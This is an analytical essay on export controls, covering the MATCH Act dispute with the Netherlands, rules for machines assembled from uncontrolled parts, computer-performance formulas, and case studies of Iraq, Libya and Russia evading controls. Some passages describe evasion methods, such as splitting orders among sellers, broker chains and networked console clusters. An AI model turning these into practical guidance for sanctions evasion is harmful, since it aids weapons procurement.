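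The House substitute would give allies more time than the Senate version. If the president signed the Senate version on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027, or until 17 August with the extension. If the substitute were signed that day instead, they would have 240 days, until 17 August, or until 16 October with a 60-day extension. The substitute would expire after five years. It would also require BIS to send is-informed letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out their new obligations and the penalties for violating them.

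Both texts reflect the fact that the leverage depends on a lack of alternatives. Under the House substitute, officials would have to assess whether China or another country of concern makes comparable equipment in large quantities. The Senate text counts a rival's tool as comparable if chipmakers based outside those countries would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's. This test would be useful for other controls too, because it gives officials a way to notice when a restriction has stopped doing much good. But it can miss some alternatives, because a Chinese plant with no access to the market leader's tool may settle for one that a Taiwanese plant would reject.

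Supporters want to close the gap between American and allied rules, as FDD Action argues in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). The gap is a problem for American toolmakers. If Washington bars them from selling to a plant that a Dutch or Japanese competitor can still supply, they lose the sale and China may still get a machine.

### The Dutch objection

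The Dutch government does not accept that another country should decide what ASML may export from the Netherlands. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to". He warned that the US bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

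ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. These losses would be serious, but ASML is not in a weak position, as demand for AI chips helped bring its sales to €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

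ASML also argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch parliament similarly warned Congress in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but Chinese purchasing policy gives it some support.

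Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. The 150-day deadline is meant to encourage agreement, but an ally negotiating under threat of American jurisdiction may feel that it is being ordered to comply.

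The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Its sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the House had passed in July. They expected a final vote before the year-end recess, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The White House had told European officials that the initiative came from Congress alone. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was preparing to appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). His government was also preparing for the bill to pass.

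## Catching a controlled capability assembled from uncontrolled parts

The content rules and the foreign direct product rules both depend on something the state already controls. The milling-machine buyer in the first section replaced the only listed part with an ordinary industrial computer, so neither set of rules applied.

Governments have four main ways to apply controls to a buyer who assembles a controlled capability from uncontrolled parts, and each depends on a different person knowing a different fact. They can treat a set of parts as the finished machine, add up the performance of linked units, control software designed to have a controlled function added, or require a licence because of what the buyer plans to do.

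### Machines shipped in pieces

Without a rule on unassembled goods, an importer could avoid a high tariff on bicycles by sending frames and wheels loose in the same box. Most countries classify goods for tariffs under the Harmonized System. Under its Rule 2(a), reproduced in a WTO document, the heading for an article also covers that article "presented unassembled or disassembled", and an unfinished article that already has the "essential character" of the finished one. Law Insider's *Unassembled or Disassembled Goods* gives the example of a Japanese company that sends a very large gas turbine to Indonesia in several lots, which Indonesian customs officers classify as one turbine.

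The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770* has a similar rule for bearings in American export law. An exporter classifies a bearing sent as a spare as a bearing, but if it is shipped as part of a complete "knocked-down" machine, the exporter classifies the machine instead. A listed bearing can therefore escape control inside an unlisted machine. By the same logic, a full set of ordinary pieces needs a licence if the machine they make is listed. Unfinished military goods in the 600 series are treated similarly. A rough casting, for example, is controlled once its shape or material clearly identifies it as a listed part.

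If the milling-machine manufacturer sent all five crates together, it would therefore need a licence. Sending them over five months makes the rule much harder to apply, because an officer who opens the third crate finds only a spindle. EU customs law lets an importer ask to have machinery in split consignments classified as one machine, but this is unlikely to expose a seller who is hiding a machine, because it depends on the importer's request.

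Export authorities rely on rules against evasion instead. The EAR prohibit any transaction intended to evade a licence requirement, and their exception for low-value exports gives splitting an order as an example of evasion. The exporter knows that the five crates belong to one contract, but officials have to discover this. If the buyer orders the bed from one firm and the spindle from another, neither exporter has sold a complete machine.

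In one case, American rules do control a combination of uncontrolled parts. A computer and the add-on boards that let it steer a machine tool may each need no licence. But the computer with the boards installed can count as a listed numerical control unit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security classifies these units by function. This applies only if someone exports the combination, so a buyer who installs the boards after importing them separately avoids the rule. Officials classify a control unit or a machine tool sent separately "without regard to the other parts of a possible system".

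### Adding up processors

A supercomputer is mostly many processors working together, and by the 1990s many of those processors were the same ones used in office computers. The US computer entry, ECCN 4A003, therefore needed an aggregation rule, which measures units by their performance when combined.

From 1991 the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reprints the old formula. The formula counted the fastest processor in full and the others in part, because processors lose time exchanging data. With fast data links, the 2nd to 32nd processors each counted at 75 per cent, the 33rd to 64th at 60 per cent, and later ones at 45 and then 30 per cent. A machine with 64 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each came to 1,000 + (31 × 750)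 + (32 × 600), or 43,450 MTOPS.

The government kept raising the limit above which exporters needed a licence for countries such as China and Russia:

| Date of change | New limit |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS (WT), on a new scale |
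| March 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 |

The formula could add processors together, but exporters applied it only to the machine they were selling. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of Congress, engineers had already linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS. The 28,000 MTOPS limit was therefore out of date the day the president announced it, because a buyer could connect small computers that needed no licence and get two and a half times the permitted performance. A research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the limit, had built such a cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster like this as a high-performance computer, even though no exporter had sold one.

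Clusters, however, performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis cited by GAO. But linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also cannot be divided among separate computers, so the limit still had some value in controlling machines that could solve them.

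GAO listed 12 alternatives, and most did nothing about clusters. Officials could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. They could control network equipment, but factories worldwide made it. They could rate a computer at its maximum expansion, so that a machine with four slots and one processor would count as a four-processor machine. GAO had recommended studying this in 1998, but the Commerce and Defense Departments never did. It would have stopped buyers from filling empty slots, but not from connecting separate machines.

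### The 2006 formula

In 2006 the United States and its Wassenaar partners replaced the formula. The old one counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had learned to do for video and sound, and this could overstate a machine's scientific ability by a factor of two. It also gave too little credit to vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered vector machines more important to national security. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), is simpler:

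APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the number of additions and multiplications a processor can do each second on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The total is in trillions of weighted operations per second, or WT.

BIS chose the first limit, 0.75 WT, partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, it stopped trying to control what a buyer could build and focused on high-end machines that few companies could make. That was sensible, because a lower limit would have restricted sales without preventing anyone from reaching that performance.

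The formula applies to processors that share memory or are connected by specially designed hardware, but not to those joined by a local area network. Without this exclusion, a few hundred networked office computers might count as a supercomputer. But the exclusion also covers most home-built clusters.

### A supercomputer made of game consoles

The US Air Force showed how much performance the exclusion could leave out. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) announced that an Air Force laboratory had built a computer from 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles and 168 graphics processors. It cost about $2 million, a tenth to a twentieth of the price of an equivalent machine.

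*Energy Efficiency Evaluation and Benchmarking of AFRL's Condor High Performance Computer*, by the laboratory's engineers Luley, Usmail and Barnell (2011), gives the figures needed for the formula and reports 1,716 consoles in use. Each could do 10.97 billion 64-bit operations a second. The console's chip does not meet the legal definition of a vector processor, so its weight is 0.3.

- One console has an APP of 0.01097 × 0.3, or about 0.0033 WT. This is less than half a per cent of the 0.75 WT limit, which was still in force in 2010.
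- If the formula applied to all 1,716 together, they would have an APP of about 5.6 WT, more than seven times the limit. A buyer would need only 228 consoles to exceed it.
- The engineers connected the consoles by Ethernet, an ordinary local network. Under the exclusion, the law would therefore see 1,716 small computers.

A foreign buyer could have bought the same consoles in a shop, though the Air Force itself was not exporting anything. In 2010 Sony, for its own reasons, made it harder to use the consoles as the Air Force had. It issued a software update that removed the option to install Linux, the operating system the Air Force used on them.

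The formula also missed most of the work the machine was built to do. The Air Force advertised 500 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Luley and colleagues estimated 41.7 trillion on 64-bit numbers, based on tests of its separate parts. The machine's engineers had rewritten their radar-imaging program to avoid nearly all 64-bit arithmetic, so the lower figure hardly mattered to them. Under the 2006 formula, a chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it does the arithmetic on shorter numbers that AI uses. Controls on AI chips therefore needed other measures, such as performance density.

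Aggregation works better when the manufacturer has designed a part to be combined, because the manufacturer can then work out the total from its own product manual without asking what the customer plans to do. ECCN 4A003 also covers boards "specially designed" or modified to work together, if the combination would exceed the limit. Suppose a board has an APP of 0.05 WT and the largest system in its product family can hold 20 of them. Together they reach 1 WT, so under the 2006 limit the entry would cover even a single board shipped alone. If the largest system held 12 boards, the total would be 0.6 WT and the entry would not cover the board.

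Ordinary machines have continued to catch up with the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it once more. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) attributes the latest increase, from 29 to 70 WT, to large database servers for banks and hospitals that were approaching the old limit. The new limit, 93 times that of 2006, was meant to allow for a few years' growth.

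### Software with a slot for encryption

Software makers can leave out the controlled function and let the customer add it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market programs only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under 13 days, and each extra bit doubles that time.

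An American company could therefore have sold an e-mail program with no encryption but with a documented slot for it. A customer abroad could then have inserted a strong module written in another country, and no encryption would have left the United States. To prevent this, officials controlled a program with an empty slot as strictly as encryption itself. IEEE's 1996 *Microsoft Crypto API Project Report* calls such products "crypto with a hole".

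Microsoft wanted Windows to accept encryption modules from many suppliers. According to the company's documentation, *CryptoAPI and the Microsoft Base Cryptographic Provider*, an interface open to any module would have made Windows ineligible for export. Microsoft therefore designed Windows to load only modules that carried its digital signature, which let it check each one against the export rules before signing. In return, according to the IEEE report, the government agreed that programs using the interface could be exported if they contained no encryption of their own.

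The EAR's definition of an "open cryptographic interface" makes the same distinction. The interface is open if a customer can insert encryption without the manufacturer's help, and signing a module counts as help. The definition does not cover a general interface that accepts any kind of add-on. This is the easiest of the four approaches to comply with, because the manufacturer needs to know only how its own product works.

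The slot rule seems to have had some effect. Strong encryption was available abroad throughout the 1990s, but the rule made it hard to fit into popular American programs. Microsoft's documentation describes the export restrictions as a very effective deterrent to strong encryption in mass-market software, though Microsoft wanted them relaxed.

The rule lost most of its purpose when the government loosened its controls on encryption itself. Commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, and from January 2000 companies could export most products with keys of any length after a technical review. Today, published encryption programs are outside the EAR if their source code meets certain conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security). A foreign customer who can download a complete encrypted e-mail program has little use for one that only has an interface for adding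 encryption. Controlling such an interface makes sense only while the encryption that fits it is hard to get, though the regulations still define the term "open cryptographic interface".

### Controls on what the buyer intends

A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items because of their end use or end user. The United States introduced broad catch-alls in 1991 under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, as it emerged that Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods for weapons work. An exporter now needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even ordinary screws, if it knows that the buyer will use the item for nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. Later rules added some military uses in countries including China and Russia.

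The European Union adopted its first catch-all in 1994. The current one, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, applies to unlisted dual-use items for three kinds of use:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles able to deliver them;
- military equipment, or its production, in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone earlier exported from the EU without permission.

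An exporter needs a licence if its government tells it that an item is or may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The American rules have no notification stage, so an exporter that knows of such a use must apply for a licence or give up the sale.

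These rules could cover the unlisted spindle and the industrial computer in the milling-machine example, because the buyer's government wanted the machine for missile work. If it had wanted an equally precise machine for car parts, most catch-alls would not apply, because they require a forbidden purpose and not just a powerful capability.

The October 2022 supercomputer rule from the previous section is an exception, because the end use it forbids is the assembled machine. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres long, 15 wide and 4 high. Ten thousand processors in that space would qualify if each did 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The definition does not exclude processors linked by a local network, as the game consoles were.

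### What a seller has to notice

The knowledge test is the same as in the foreign direct product rules, so awareness of a high probability is enough. Officials can infer this awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning more.

BIS's guidance lists "red flags", which are signs that a buyer may be hiding a product's real use or destination. Examples include a small bakery ordering a sophisticated laser, or a customer who turns down routine installation and training, pays cash for an expensive machine, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. A company that sees a red flag has to ask about it. The sale can go ahead if the answer is convincing; otherwise, the company should hold the order or take the matter to BIS. The company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with a product.

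The duty is limited because a seller who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says. A buyer with a believable story can therefore deceive an honest seller. An order for 228 game consoles and no games should make a seller ask questions, but the buyer might avoid them by ordering ten consoles from each of 23 shops.

Penalties can be serious when the facts are clear. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine for sending computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a licence. The case depended on what the company had reason to believe about how the laboratory would use the computers.

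### Is-informed letters

Governments often know more about a buyer than the seller does, but cannot publish what they know without exposing their sources. BIS can instead tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export, or any export of certain items to a certain customer, now needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use. The letter need not set out the evidence. Once notified, the company cannot argue that it did not know. BIS can also give the notice orally, if it follows up in writing within two working days.

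Letters also let BIS impose a control quickly, before it writes a public rule. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD about sales of their best AI chips to China, six weeks before it issued general rules on such chips. Nvidia warned investors that this could affect about $400 million of sales in that quarter. In May 2025 BIS sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, and withdrew them in July as part of a trade deal. The AI developer Anthropic received a letter in June 2026.

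A letter is fast, but nobody outside the government comments on it in advance, and others may learn of it only if the recipient discloses it. It also binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes to one maker of spindles, the buyer can try another, and the first company has lost a sale for nothing unless its competitors receive letters too.

### Vague rules and honest sellers

Exporters complain that catch-alls make them responsible for judging a buyer's intentions. A list entry for a pump gives its dimensions and materials, but the catch-all standard of "high probability" has no numerical threshold. Large companies can pay for staff and screening software, while a small firm may refuse a harmless order from an unfamiliar country because it can't afford to investigate. A dishonest seller doesn't ask what the buyer intends, and prosecutors then have to prove what the seller knew.

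These complaints are fair, but the alternative is to rely on lists, which can't anticipate every substitute. Officials in 2006 would have had little reason to list a game console as a supercomputer part, and listing it later would have restricted millions of ordinary sales to stop a few unusual ones. A catch-all leaves those ordinary sales alone. It is hard to establish how many dangerous sales a catch-all prevents, because a seller who turns down an order leaves no licence record.

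The burden is easiest to justify when the seller deals directly with the customer and knows the product's uses well, as a maker of precision spindles usually does. It is much harder to justify for a shop selling consoles or a distributor three steps from the final user. In those cases, the government will usually have to identify the buyer it wants to stop and warn the sellers.

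## Checking whether controls on parts worked: Iraq, Libya and Russia

Iraq, Libya and Russia each tried to build weapons from parts bought abroad, and each left good evidence of what it obtained. UN inspectors searched Iraq's factories and purchase records after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya opened its nuclear programme to inspection in 2003, and Ukraine has recovered Russian missiles and drones since 2022.

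This evidence is skewed in favour of the critics of export controls, because foreign chips in wrecked missiles reveal sales that went through but not orders that suppliers refused. The Iraqi and Libyan records are more balanced because they also include attempted purchases that failed.

### Scuds made from other Scuds

In the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran, Iraq had Soviet Scud-B missiles with a range of about 300 km. They could not reach Tehran, although Iranian Scuds could hit Baghdad. Iraq tried to buy longer-range missiles but failed, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the main public account by the UN inspectors.

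In 1986 Iraqi engineers began modifying the Scuds instead. They kept the engine, reduced the warhead to 300 kg, enlarged the propellant tanks with sections cut from other Scuds, and adjusted the guidance. About a year later, the new missile, the Al Hussein, flew more than 600 km. At first each one took two or three Scuds to build, so 100 Scuds would have made only 33 to 50 Al Husseins. Tests used up more than 50 others. Iraq bought another 378 Scuds to keep the project going, and fired 189 Al Husseins at Tehran and other Iranian cities between February and April 1988.

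Controls on parts would not have stopped this, because Iraq bought complete missiles and took them apart. The missile regime's presumption of denial covers complete Scuds, but the regime began only in 1987 and the Soviet Union was not a member.

Iraq did much worse when it tried to make the parts itself. It planned to build 1,000 missiles largely from scratch, but told inspectors it had not completed an operational one by January 1991 (US Department of Defense). It said it made about 80 major engine subsystems and rejected 53 of them. It never managed to produce gyroscopes or accelerometers, the instruments that sense a missile's rotation and acceleration. Its engineers had hundreds of Soviet examples to copy, but UNMOVIC concluded that taking them apart could not teach the necessary skills. The missile regime's worry about buyers who "duplicate" a subsystem was therefore more justified for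 airframes than for guidance instruments.

### The clustered launcher and the engine nobody would sell

Iraq next put five lengthened Scuds side by side as the first stage of a space launcher, the Al Abid. Iraq declared the project civilian, but General Amer al-Sa'adi, who oversaw it, told inspectors that he had always meant to base a missile for a nuclear weapon on the launcher's second stage.

The only launch took place in December 1989, with steel dummies in place of the upper stages. The five engines worked together until the vehicle exploded after 45 seconds. Iraq suspected that explosive bolts meant to separate the stages had fired early. A longer account by UNMOVIC attributes the quick progress partly to foreign help, including designs from the Space Research Corporation, a company in Belgium run by the gun designer Gerald Bull.

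The second stage needed a more powerful engine than the Scud's. Al-Sa'adi visited two countries to try to buy one. Both offered to launch Iraq's satellite but refused to sell the engine. Iraq then tried to improve the Scud engine with a longer nozzle and a more energetic fuel. In a test in December 1990, the nozzle extension melted, and the test failed after 14 seconds. The invasion of Kuwait had already disrupted the project, so nobody can know whether Iraq would have solved the problem with more time. Still, the refusals left Iraq with an engine that barely met its minimum requirements, and it spent the following year trying to work around the lack of a better one.

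### The supergun sold as pipes

Bull was also designing a gun for Iraq, with a barrel one metre wide inside, to fire projectiles hundreds of kilometres. British companies made the barrel in sections. In June 1988 one of them, Walter Somers, asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to the Space Research Corporation. In July Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes for Iraq, supposedly for making polyethylene. The department told both firms that they did not need licences, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

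On 10 April 1990, customs officers at Teesport stopped eight large tubes bound for Iraq. Defence experts identified them as parts of a huge gun. By then Iraq had received 44 other pieces, but a British minister said Iraq could not complete the gun without the eight tubes. Iraq had already fired a smaller prototype with a 350 mm bore.

British law controlled gun components. The minister said the department would have required licences, and refused them, if it had known what the tubes were for. He also defended the department's failure to act on Bull's involvement by saying that the need for a licence depended on the item, "not necessarily on the end user". A catch-all control could have applied whatever the tubes looked like, but only if the licensing staff had heard the suspicions others already held.

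Some officials had heard them. Walter Somers had told the government that it was worried about the order, and a Defence Ministry scientist had listed gun barrels among the likely uses. Sir Richard Scott's official inquiry, quoted in The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996), found that the trade department made no written record of the warning. Its licensing staff therefore could not connect the two companies' orders. This is the problem of the five crates in the first section, made harder because there were two sellers.

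Nobody was convicted over the tubes. The prosecution withdrew the criminal charges in November 1990 (Hansard (1992)). The seizure probably ended the project, though its designer, Bull, had been murdered in Brussels three weeks earlier.

### Air-defence engines in a ground-attack missile

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq could keep its SA-2 air-defence missiles and develop short-range missiles to use against ground targets. Inspectors soon saw that a range limit alone was hard to enforce during development, because a manufacturer can shorten a test flight by loading less fuel or shutting the engine down early.

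They therefore added limits on the parts. In 1994 they told Iraq to limit the diameter of one new missile's body to 600 mm, and in 1997 they banned any use of SA-2 parts in ground-attack missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these rules, but it produced no missiles that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998.

In 2001 Iraq began developing the Al Samoud 2, which had an SA-2 engine and a body 760 mm wide, up from 500 mm in an earlier version. Each metre of the new body had 2.3 times the volume of the earlier one, whereas a body at the 600 mm limit would have had only 1.44 times. Iraq imported about 380 SA-2 engines in breach of UN sanctions and stripped parts from around 180 of its own SA-2s, according to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003). It built the guidance system from parts of three older types of missile. The result was stable in flight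 but performed relatively poorly.

When inspectors returned in late 2002, Iraq itself declared the missiles and the engine imports. In 13 of 40 test flights, the missiles had exceeded the 150 km limit, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. In February 2003 an international panel found that the design could exceed the limit, and the inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq had made 97, and the inspectors had supervised the destruction of 72 by the time they withdrew before the American-led invasion in March.

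The difference between the two periods is some of the best evidence that a rule on reusing parts can work. Iraq had the engines and many of the same engineers throughout, but it produced the missile only after the inspectors left. Iraq also had more oil income in the later years, so the inspectors' absence is probably not the whole explanation. The earlier rule relied on cameras, tags on equipment and regular visits, which an ordinary licensing office does not have.

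### How much the controls slowed Iraq

Until the mid-1980s Iraq could order most of what it wanted directly from manufacturers, because no international controls covered missile technology or dual-use chemical and biological equipment. When governments began to require licences, Iraq switched to buying through chains of brokers. The brokers obtained false end-user certificates in other countries, opened bank accounts at each stage and moved the goods through several ports. UNMOVIC reported that these extra steps significantly increased the price, but did not say by how much.

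Iraq acquired more than 1,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons through these chains. Its biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a new plant, so it took over civilian equipment, including a livestock vaccine factory. The controls made the work of both programmes harder but did not end it.

The controls may have had more effect on the BADR-2000, a two-stage missile with an intended range of 750 km. Iraq was developing it with Argentina and Egypt, and by 1989 had spent at least $400 million but had been unable to build the necessary production facilities (NTI). The inspectors concluded that the missile regime had harmed the project. Disputes among the three partners also contributed, so the failure cannot be attributed to the regime alone.

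Iraq told inspectors that the controls of the late 1980s had significantly affected its chemical, biological and missile programmes. It may have exaggerated the effect, because it had a reason to make its programmes look less advanced than they were. The inspectors judged that licensing significantly slowed and limited Iraq's purchases before 1991 but did not stop them.

### Libya's made-to-order centrifuges

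A gas centrifuge separates the lighter form of uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. A weapons programme needs thousands of these machines. Libya spent the 1980s trying to develop one with the help of a foreign expert and never got it to work. In 1997 it began receiving machines and parts from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer.

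Libya first bought 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a newer type. The supply network divided the work among suppliers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, traced components and equipment to companies and other entities in 13 countries (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008)).

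One supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. A report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes how the network hid the purpose of its order. Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir told SCOPE the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to run the work. When each part was finished, Tinner collected the drawing. He also erased the computer files, and said he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE made 14 types of part, for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million), and shipped them to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003.

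Several rules might have stopped the order, but each left a gap:

- **The metal.** SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists aluminium alloys only if they can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. SCOPE's grades typically reach about 310, so nobody needed a licence for them.
- **The finished parts.** The group's list does include centrifuge housings and certain pumps "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment. But Malaysia was not a member, and its atomic energy law did not cover such parts.
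- **The buyer.** The customer on the documents was a trading company in Dubai, so the paperwork gave SCOPE no reason to think of Libya.

When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, even the experts could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. They said they would need to see much more of the assembly. The police were defending SCOPE, a Malaysian company whose managers could have asked more questions about a consultant who took away every drawing. But the experts' difficulty is believable, since a spacer or a flange looks much the same in many machines.

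The scheme came to light when American and British intelligence agencies learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from the Gulf to Libya (DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*). On 4 October 2003 officials searched it in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. The police list of SCOPE's parts on board totals about 25,000 pieces, including 2,208 casings, which were enough for 22 per cent of the machines Libya had ordered. The searchers missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, according to IAEA officials quoted by Arms Control Today.

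The agencies may have had a source inside the network. Some reports say that Tinner was working for the CIA by 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors say his formal relationship with the agency began in 2003 (Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*). The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found trunks of designs from Khan's laboratory (Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*). Neither the seizure nor the raid began with a customs officer or exporter noticing a suspicious part.

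Libya had not enriched any uranium when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It had tested a single older centrifuge successfully in 2000 and had begun linking others together, but never finished a group. It had received large numbers of parts for the newer type, but none of the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make because they have to survive extreme speeds for years. The network had supplied a machine workshop so that Libya could make parts it could not buy.

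Export controls may help explain why the rotors never came, but the IAEA did not give a reason, and the programme ended only about a year after the bulk deliveries began. Libya's shortage of trained engineers was probably at least as important. In the 1980s, Libyan officials turned down an offer from Khan because they thought the technology was too demanding.

### Foreign electronics in Russian weapons

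In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a study of Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. RUSI found at least 450 types of foreign-made electronic component in 27 systems (RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022)). News reports often shortened this to "450 components", but the figure counts different models, and a single missile can contain many copies of one model.

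American companies appear to have made 318 of the 450 types of part, or 71 per cent, according to RUSI's *Devastating drone strikes hit Russian microchip factory* (2023). Only about 80 types, or 18 per cent, were subject to export controls (Institute of Export & International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine*). Many of the others were ordinary parts also used in household goods such as microwave ovens.

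Russia had acquired this technology in the years before the invasion (HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022). The count therefore reflects the earlier, weaker rules more than the controls imposed in 2022. Catch-all controls on military use already applied to Russia and could have covered even the unlisted parts. But a distributor selling a tray of $2 chips to a Moscow electronics dealer would seldom have known they would go into a missile.

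Jack Watling, who co-wrote the study, said in 2022 that Russia would be unable to replace the weapons it had used if governments could deny it these parts (RUSI's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022)), but governments never managed to cut off the supply. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later agreed on a common high-priority list, which had 50 customs codes by 2024. Officials compiled it largely from what investigators had found in recovered weapons. Its top tier has four groups of integrated circuits, and the lower tiers cover other electronics, mechanical parts such as bearings, and manufacturing and test equipment.

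Listing goods by customs code helps banks and customs officers, who can look for a code on an invoice without understanding the product. But one code covers processors for both washing machines and missiles, so a match does not show that a shipment is dangerous. Many of the chips also reach Russia through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and other places that do not apply the Western controls.

Trade data suggest that Russia found other suppliers fairly quickly. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods on the list in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. However, economists at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere. Part of that increase may reflect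 Russia buying better models, but a gap this large suggests that the controls substantially raised Russia's costs. Higher prices also mean that Russia received fewer goods for its money, so import values understate the controls' effect.

The parts have nonetheless kept arriving in large numbers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched in one night in October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign-made components. This is a wartime government's estimate, made without taking apart all 549 weapons, and Ukraine used it to argue for tighter sanctions. Even if the true number is half that, Russia was getting tens of thousands of foreign electronic parts more than three years after the controls began.

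### Scarce parts and common parts

By Zelensky's figures, each weapon contained an average of 187 foreign components. Suppose each component normally costs $5 and smugglers charge $15. The controls then add $1,870 to the cost of a weapon, which is less than 4 per cent for a drone that costs $50,000. If each component weighs a gram, the whole night's supply would weigh about 100 kg and fit in the back of a car. A government at war will pay that much extra, and inspectors have little chance of finding such a small cargo.

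Rocket engines and precise gyroscopes are different because few factories make them and their makers usually know the customer. When two countries refused to sell Iraq an engine, Iraq had no third supplier and could not build the engine itself. UNMOVIC drew the same lesson from guidance systems and considered controls on gyroscopes, accelerometers and complete guidance sets essential. Similarly, Huawei could replace many ordinary suppliers more easily than it could replace TSMC.

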